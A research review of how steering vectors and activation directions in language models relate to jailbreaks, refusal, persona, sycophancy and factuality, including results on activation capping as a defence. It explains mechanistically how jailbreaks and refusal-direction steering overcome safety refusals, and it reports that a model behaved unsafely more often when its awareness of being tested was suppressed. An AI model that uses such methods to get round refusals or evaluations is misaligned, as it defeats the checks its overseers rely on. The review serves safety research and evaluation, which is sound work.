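Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a mechanism shared by very different jailbreaks. They collected 26 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they compared the activation of the request's last token with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over many requests. This "jailbreak vector" is therefore the average shift in activation that the jailbreak prompt causes.

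They then subtracted each vector in a middle layer while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, mostly of other types. In a second version, they first removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction, which they computed from harmful and harmless requests much as Arditi's group had. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still succeeded:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
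|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak thus counteracted nearly all the other types, even when it came from jailbreaks that contain meaningless strings of characters. In the first four models, the vectors also pointed in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66. A vector from an unsuccessful jailbreak and one for happiness were much less similar to them. Adding jailbreak vectors to runs on plain harmful requests made the models comply far more often than adding random vectors did.

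Noise explains some of the reduction, since random vectors also stopped 15% to 43% of the jailbreaks. Subtracting jailbreak vectors worked almost perfectly on Qwen, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 16 points. The other models lost at most 5 points.

These results are good evidence that the jailbreaks have something in common, but subtraction alone can't show that they work by the same mechanism. Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and in most of the models, subtracting a jailbreak vector adds some of that direction. Subtraction could therefore stop a jailbreak that doesn't affect the harmfulness direction itself.

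In most of the models tested, effective jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, as one would expect if they hid the request's harmfulness. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked drop in similarity to the refusal direction under jailbreak prompts.

But the size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. One of the two types with the largest drops succeeded on only about a third of requests in Vicuna 13B, while another type, with a smaller drop, succeeded on about 96% in Qwen. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes recognise a harmful request and still fail to refuse, or that its tendency to follow instructions may be stronger than its tendency to refuse. Jailbreaks may also work in other ways, at least in MPT 7B, where the table shows that the vectors worked almost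 as well without their harmfulness part.

The relationship may be closer when the attack stays the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave two Llama 2 models different personas and tested one attack. The activations' extent along the refusal direction correlated with the attack's success, with coefficients of magnitude 0.95 to 0.98. The reported p-values imply only about five personas, so these correlations are less precise than they look.

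Ball and colleagues did not test many-shot jailbreaks and warn that these may work quite differently.

### Vectors for unrelated traits

If a model's refusals depend on a few directions, a steering vector for some other trait could accidentally change how often the model refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with difference-of-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured how many of 100 harmful requests the models answered, both without a jailbreak and with each of two simple ones.

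Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points on plain requests but often above 30 with a jailbreak.

The larger changes under attack could occur even if the two methods don't reinforce each other, because the same increase in the log-odds of compliance can raise the success rate by different amounts. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a success rate of 4% to 24%, but one of 30% to 76%.

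The cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on jailbreaks much better than the trait's meaning, which did not predict it well. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, for instance, made jailbreaks less successful. For one of the two jailbreaks, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance between vectors in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Vectors pointing away from the refusal direction made the jailbreak more successful. Such a vector also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so it seems to have made the model more compliant in general.

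Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the changes in safety by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. If that part had caused the changes, removing it should have eliminated most of them.

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction can predict its effect well without causing most of it, because vectors that oppose this direction may also contain other changes that weaken refusal. Li and colleagues suggest that safety involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. Either way, the single refusal direction seems to be a good marker for a larger set of changes. This is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-route claim, that every intervention reduces refusal by moving activations along one line.

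### More examples, greater distance

Mishra and colleagues directly compared many-shot prompts with refusal steering in Llama-3.2-1B. They steered the model against refusal, recorded its answers to harmful requests, and used these answers as examples in prompts with 1 to 64 shots. For ten test requests, they then measured the distance between the activations under each many-shot prompt and those under steering. They compared activations at the tokens of the request and the steered answer, which were identical in both runs.

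The distance was smallest with no examples and increased as Mishra and colleagues added more. The model also refused less often, mainly at 32 and 64 examples. They conclude that many-shot jailbreaks reach a similar result to refusal steering by a different mechanism.

The behavioural evidence is weaker than the success rates suggest, because the researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. In one published sample, the 64-shot answer contained none of those phrases but was about something harmless and didn't fulfil the request. Some of the measured successes may therefore be cases where a small model lost track of the question. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly with the number of examples, and the success rates followed a different pattern. Still, no many-shot prompt brought the activations close to the steered ones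 in any model.

### What the distance measures

A long prompt changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, and total distance includes all of them. These changes come from differences in the topic, the format, the expected style of the answer and the position of every later token.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first measuring its extent along the refusal direction and the second everything else that a context changes. These values are invented:

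| Run | Activation | Distance from steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| No examples | (4, 0) | 4 |
| 8 examples | (3, 3) | 4.2 |
| 64 examples | (1, 6) | 6.1 |

The distance grows with the number of examples, just as Mishra and colleagues found, even though 64 examples move the activation three quarters of the way along the refusal direction.

In general, let s be the shift that steering causes and Δ the shift that the examples cause. The squared distance between the two runs is

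‖Δ − s‖² = ‖s‖² − 2Δ·s + ‖Δ‖².

Adding examples reduces the distance only if 2Δ·s is larger than ‖Δ‖², where Δ is the shift from the examples and s is the shift from steering. If the two shifts have a cosine of 0.3, Δ must be less than 0.6 times as long as s. A longer Δ increases the distance even though it points partly the same way as s. Mishra and colleagues' result therefore shows that the states differ, but not whether the examples also lower the part of the activation that controls refusal.

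Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring that part. They put 1 to 16 harmful examples before one harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and plotted the request's last activation on a plane fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts. The activations moved steadily toward the harmless side as the number of examples grew, and were on that side by 16.

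This supports the idea that many-shot jailbreaks and refusal steering work in the same way, because removing the refusal direction also makes activations on harmful requests more like those on harmless ones. But the plane's axes are the two main directions of variation in the activations, and the refusal direction may not be one of them. Crossing to the harmless side also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer, since the many-shot attack on Qwen succeeded for fewer than half of the requests.

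Chen and colleagues explain the shift with Dherin and colleagues' result that a context acts like a weight update, and describe the examples as a temporary form of harmful training. That result holds for any context, so it can't explain why these examples weaken refusal. Their formula for the shift also averages the examples' contributions, so with a fixed step size and similar examples, the shift should stay about the same size as examples are added, but the measured shift grew.

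A better test would measure the shift along the refusal direction at each shot count and then match it by steering. In the invented case, steering at three quarters of full strength gives (1, 0), which matches the activation after 64 examples along the refusal direction. If the model complies equally often in both runs, that direction could account for the many-shot effect. If it complies much more often when given the examples, they must also act in some other way. The researchers would need a control prompt with 64 harmless examples to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of a long context. They should also judge whether each answer fulfils the request, not just whether it lacks a refusal.

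### Persona answers and harmful requests

Bigelow and colleagues present the belief account's crossover formula as a prediction for many-shot jailbreaking, but their data consist of "Yes" and "No" answers to questions about personas. These questions contain no harmful request for the model to refuse, and a model that agrees with a psychopathic statement hasn't helped anyone do harm. The formula's good fit shows that examples and steering combine predictably when a model adopts a persona, but it isn't evidence about compliance with harmful requests.

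Many-shot jailbreaks and refusal steering may be connected. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues that refusal depends on the persona a model has adopted. If so, examples that change the persona could weaken refusal indirectly. To test the formula on jailbreaks, researchers would have to vary the number of harmful examples and the strength of refusal steering together, and record how often the model complies.

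A result from Chen and colleagues suggests that Bigelow and colleagues' formula would need changes. In the formula, a conflicting example cancels one fitting example wherever it stands, so one refusal should hardly matter among dozens of harmful answers. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refused request to many-shot jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate on HarmBench fell from 63.5% to 4.2% when the example came after the user's request, but only to 42.5% when it was in the middle of the harmful examples and to 58.0% when it was at the start.

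An example placed after the request is unusual evidence, however, because the model then starts its answer right after a refusal and may simply continue in the same way. Chen and colleagues say the added example moves the request's activation back to the safe region. This can't happen in a standard transformer, because later text doesn't change the activations of earlier tokens, so the effect must arise at the tokens after the request.

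### Testing models with prompts and with steering

Mishra and colleagues' warning that successful steering is no proof of a weakness to prompts doesn't depend on their distance measure. To illustrate it, they compared refusal steering with one simple prompt-based attack on 572 harmful requests, again counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success:

| Model | No attack | Prompt attack | Steering |
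|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The last model had gone through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely despite harmful changes to its activations. It resisted the prompt attack completely, but steering still worked on it. An evaluator who used only steering would have rated it nearly as vulnerable as the original model. Calling it safe based on this prompt alone would also be premature, because a different prompt might work.

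A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that removing the refusal direction would work, because the jailbreak adds tokens that can affect every layer, and its effect may not lie along that direction at all. A failed attempt at steering may only mean that the experimenter chose a poor vector, layer or strength.

Which test matters depends on who has access to the model's weights. Anyone who can download the weights can edit the model's activations, so steering is a realistic attack on open models. Users of a closed model can usually send only text, so the success rate of prompts better measures what they can do. Developers of closed models can still learn from steering. Mishra and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but behaved unsafely more often when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness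 of being tested. In one trial, the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8%. That result raises a doubt about the standard tests, although the steering may have changed more than the model's awareness.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a steering vector for an apparently unrelated trait can make ordinary jailbreaks work much better. Developers who use steering in a product would therefore also need to repeat their prompt-based safety tests with the vector switched on, at the strength users will encounter.

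## What steering directions show about the effect of a context

Researchers can also use a steering direction to measure what a context has done to a model. If a prompt moves the model's activations along the direction for sycophancy, researchers might be able to use the distance to predict how sycophantic the answer will be before the model starts writing.

Such a measurement could support three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Prediction is the claim that we can predict the model's behaviour from an activation's position along the direction. Mediation is the claim that the context changes the behaviour by moving activations along the direction. Completeness is the claim that the context changes nothing else.

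Part of an activation can predict a context's effect on a model's answer without mediating that effect. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the log-odds of a flattering answer equal the second. A prompt that raises both numbers by 2 also raises the log-odds by 2, so the change in the first number predicts the effect perfectly. But resetting the first number to its old value would not change the log-odds.

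### Projecting an activation onto a direction

The usual measurement is a projection, which Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, write as

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖,

where a is the activation, b is the steering vector and ‖b‖ is the vector's length. Take b = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the activation is (2, 1) without a system prompt, the projection is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If a system prompt changes the activation to (5, 3), the projection rises to (15 + 12)/5 = 5.4, so the prompt has moved the activation 3.4 along the direction.

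Dividing by the vector's length once more, as Karny and colleagues do, gives 0.68 and puts the shift on the scale of steering strength. Adding 0.68·b to the original activation gives (4.04, 3.72), which also has a projection of 5.4. The prompted activation still differs from this by (0.96, −0.72), but that difference is at right angles to b, so it doesn't affect the projection.

Where the experimenter reads the activation also matters. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses two readings, one at the last token of the prompt and one averaged over the response. Only the first comes before the behaviour. An average over a flattering response may be high simply because the text is flattering.

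Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and steer character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait. A language model responds under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to suppress it, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. *Where is the Mind?* describes experiments in which adding such a vector brought out misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour. These experiments don't show that a prompt for the same behaviour works through that direction.

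The standard extraction method doesn't give a usable vector for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sorted 53 traits in two open models and labelled some "intractable" because the method failed on them. A monitor based on persona vectors could not measure those traits.

### Persona scores for system prompts

Karny and colleagues built a tool that predicts a chatbot's personality from its system prompt and shows the prediction to people before they talk to the chatbot. They computed persona vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B. For each trait, the model answered 40 questions under five pairs of opposing system prompts, which gave 400 responses. The researchers kept only the responses that a judge model rated as fitting the prompt. They scored a new system prompt by projecting the activation of its last token onto each vector.

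Karny and colleagues checked the scores against system prompts that another language model wrote to express each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. They suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on request, and that refusals may have left fewer good examples for the safety-related traits.

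This check compares the scores with what the prompts requested, not with what the chatbot then did. It shows that activations along these directions reflect the wording of an instruction. A request for toxicity could therefore score high even if the model refused it. The researchers also picked the layer that gave the best average fit on these same prompts, so new prompts would probably fit less well. Shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

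The same gap affects the study's finding about users. Eighty people designed an emotional-support chatbot and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. Their guesses differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of 15 traits, which Karny and colleagues take as a sign that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the scores are also predictions, so some of the differences could come from errors in the scores.

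Graded prompts are also an easy test because they differ so much from each other. The invented numbers below show how a projection can correlate strongly with behaviour and still be useless for comparing similar prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Projections | Trait shown in the answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages the trait | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 10, 11 |
| Encourages the trait | 8, 9, 10 | 81, 80, 81 |

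Over all six prompts the correlation is about 0.97, but within each kind of prompt it is zero. Anyone who reads the prompts can already tell the two kinds apart. A monitor would be most useful for prompts that look alike, for example to find out which of many prompts asking for a "supportive" chatbot will make it sycophantic. A study of persona vectors should therefore report the correlation within each kind as well as overall.

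### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether a projection of a model's activations predicts what the model does next. They looked for the main way activations differ between personas in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role. The researchers averaged each role's activations over the responses in which the model took on that role, then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

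In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary responses, given without a role, lay very close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of these responses minus the average over all the fully played roles.

They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Activations stayed near the Assistant end when the users wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of a user's message predicted 53–77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous response. The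 latest message therefore seems to matter more than the model's earlier position, although that message also depends on what came before.

To test whether the projection predicts compliance with harmful requests, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each with one of 440 harmful requests at a time and recorded how often the model complied. The model complied more often when the opening response was further from the Assistant end. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection explained about 15–27% of the variance in compliance.

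The researchers read the activations before the harmful request arrived, so this is a real prediction. The projection is better for ruling out harm than for finding it, because responses near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, while responses far from it sometimes did and sometimes didn't. For example, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Two contexts can therefore have nearly the same projection and different effects on behaviour, which counts against completeness.

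Some of the correlation may also come from differences between roles that are already obvious from the system prompt. Comparing the ten opening exchanges within each role would show how much the projection adds. One of the case studies suggests that the projection can track changes within a conversation. The user gave Qwen a jailbreak prompt to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's projection fell. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, the projection returned to the normal range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs.

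### Holding activations in place

Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis, with a method they call activation capping. It changes an activation h to

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction as the vector (3, 4) above, and τ = 3. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 1 too low, so the method adds v once and gives (2.6, 1.8). The activation (5, 3) is already at 5.4 and doesn't change.

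They applied the cap to every token at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set τ near the average for ordinary Assistant responses. Across 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall. They chose the layers and τ after comparing many settings on these measures, so the results may be slightly worse on new tests. When they replayed conversations in which the uncapped models had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, the capped models hedged or suggested talking to other people.

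Capping comes closer to a test of mediation than adding a vector to an ordinary prompt does, because the jailbreak stays in the context but works less often. But the cap raises every low projection to the same minimum instead of restoring the value it would have had without the jailbreak. So, like Ball and colleagues' subtraction of jailbreak vectors, it might stop a jailbreak that works in another way. The remaining harmful responses could mean that the jailbreaks also work in other ways, or only that the minimum was too low.

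### Removing a direction when the user objects

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested mediation more directly. A model answers a trivia question correctly, and the user then objects, for example, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection is the added context, and the behaviour studied is switching to a wrong answer.

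One study of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights compared objections that made the model change its answer with objections to the same question that didn't. The difference in mean activations between the two groups, read just before the second answer, gave a direction for giving in. The study then tested how well projection onto this direction separated the two outcomes on held-out questions. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model changed its answer has a higher projection than a randomly chosen case where it kept its answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the three models with at least 7 billion weights reached the threshold of 0.70 set in advance.

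For three of the eight models, they removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and asked new questions:

| Model | Prediction score | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

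Qwen2.5-7B switched about 27% less often. The share of responses that gave no clear answer barely changed, so the model did not become vaguer instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projection predicted switching, but removing the direction made no detectable difference. This shows in a real model that a direction that predicts a behavior doesn't necessarily mediate it.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction that predicts well is more likely to have a causal role. The idea is plausible, but a clear effect in one of three models is little evidence for it. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, so that result doesn't rule out an effect. The Llama test had a technical problem, because about 13% of responses fell into repetition both with and without the removal.

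The 27% might understate how much of the effect depends on the direction. When several features carry the same information, removing one leaves the others in place, so the test underestimates their combined effect (*Many Are My Names*, 2026). The direction may also partly reflect how the user objected. Objections to the same question differed in type, such as an emotional appeal or a reference to an expert, and some of the separation in the larger models was already present in the first layer, before the model could have computed whether to give in.

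### Directions whose meaning changes during a conversation

All these measurements assume that a direction found in one context represents the same thing in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They paired yes/no questions with each possible answer and trained a linear classifier to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No".

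The researchers started by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two wrong answers. The model's accuracy on basic science questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the projections flipped, so that false answers fell on the factual side. The classifier might have learned which answer the prompt calls for rather than which one is true, so the researchers trained a new classifier on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt and used it in the rest of the study.

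The new direction also flipped on some questions. The researchers replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, an AI talks about its own consciousness, and in the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table gives the share of questions Gemma answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
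|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The projections changed in the same pattern. Factual answers to science questions stayed on the factual side, but factual and non-factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic swapped sides. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the projections switched back and forth as Gemma took each part. Science-fiction stories, including one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations change with the role the model is playing.

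The direction can't simply have reversed its meaning, because it still sorted the science questions correctly. A projection onto it could therefore still measure what the conversation did to the model. But someone who used the direction as a lie detector would conclude that the model was telling the truth about chakras when it got every question wrong.

Prompting a role doesn't always have this effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and projected statements from the period onto a direction for truth. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character in every test response. But false statements that the character would have believed scored only slightly higher than false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.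 These results may differ from Lampinen and colleagues' because the conversations in that study had the model assert the disputed claims over several turns, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts mainly described a person.

The effect of steering can also change with the context. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". Steering along it made Gemma answer "Yes" to the chakra questions more often when there was no conversation, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering worked the same way before and after the conversation.

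This is a problem for Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which a unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context, because here the amount appears to have changed sign. The test was small, with two conversations and one model, and it used long conversations rather than a growing number of examples. It also doesn't show whether the factuality direction affects the answers, since the researchers read that direction only after the model had answered.

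One way to check a direction is to fit it again in each context and compare the results. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a direction that indicates agreement separately at each turn of a discussion. The directions were most alike for neighbouring turns and became more alike later in the discussion. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that the activations for several persona attributes kept a stable structure across turns, though the change in one model, Llama, slightly exceeded the limit set in advance. How far a direction can be trusted in a new context seems to depend on the concept and the model.

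### An experiment that would test mediation

Removing a direction sets an activation's projection onto it to zero, and capping raises the projection to a fixed minimum. A better test of whether a context acts through the direction would give each token the projection it has without the context. The experimenter would run the same question and response with and without the context. In the run with the context, they would replace the projection at every shared token with its value from the other run and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They would have to do this at every layer, or attention heads in later layers could bring the shift back from the context's tokens.

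If a model flatters the user in 10% of answers without the prompt, 70% with it, and 40% with the prompt but with the projections set back to their values without it, the edit has undone half of the prompt's effect in percentage points, or about 41% of it in log-odds. Repeating the edit with random directions would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model in general. The experimenter should also repeat the test with a direction fitted after the prompt, since a direction found in another context may no longer be the one the model uses.

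The reverse experiment leaves the prompt out and sets each token's projection onto the direction to the value it has with the prompt. If flattery then rises from 10% to only 20%, moving along the direction isn't enough to reproduce the prompt's effect. Even a rise to 70% would show only that it is enough to reproduce the effect on flattery. The prompt might also make the answers longer or less accurate, and the experimenter would have to measure those changes separately.
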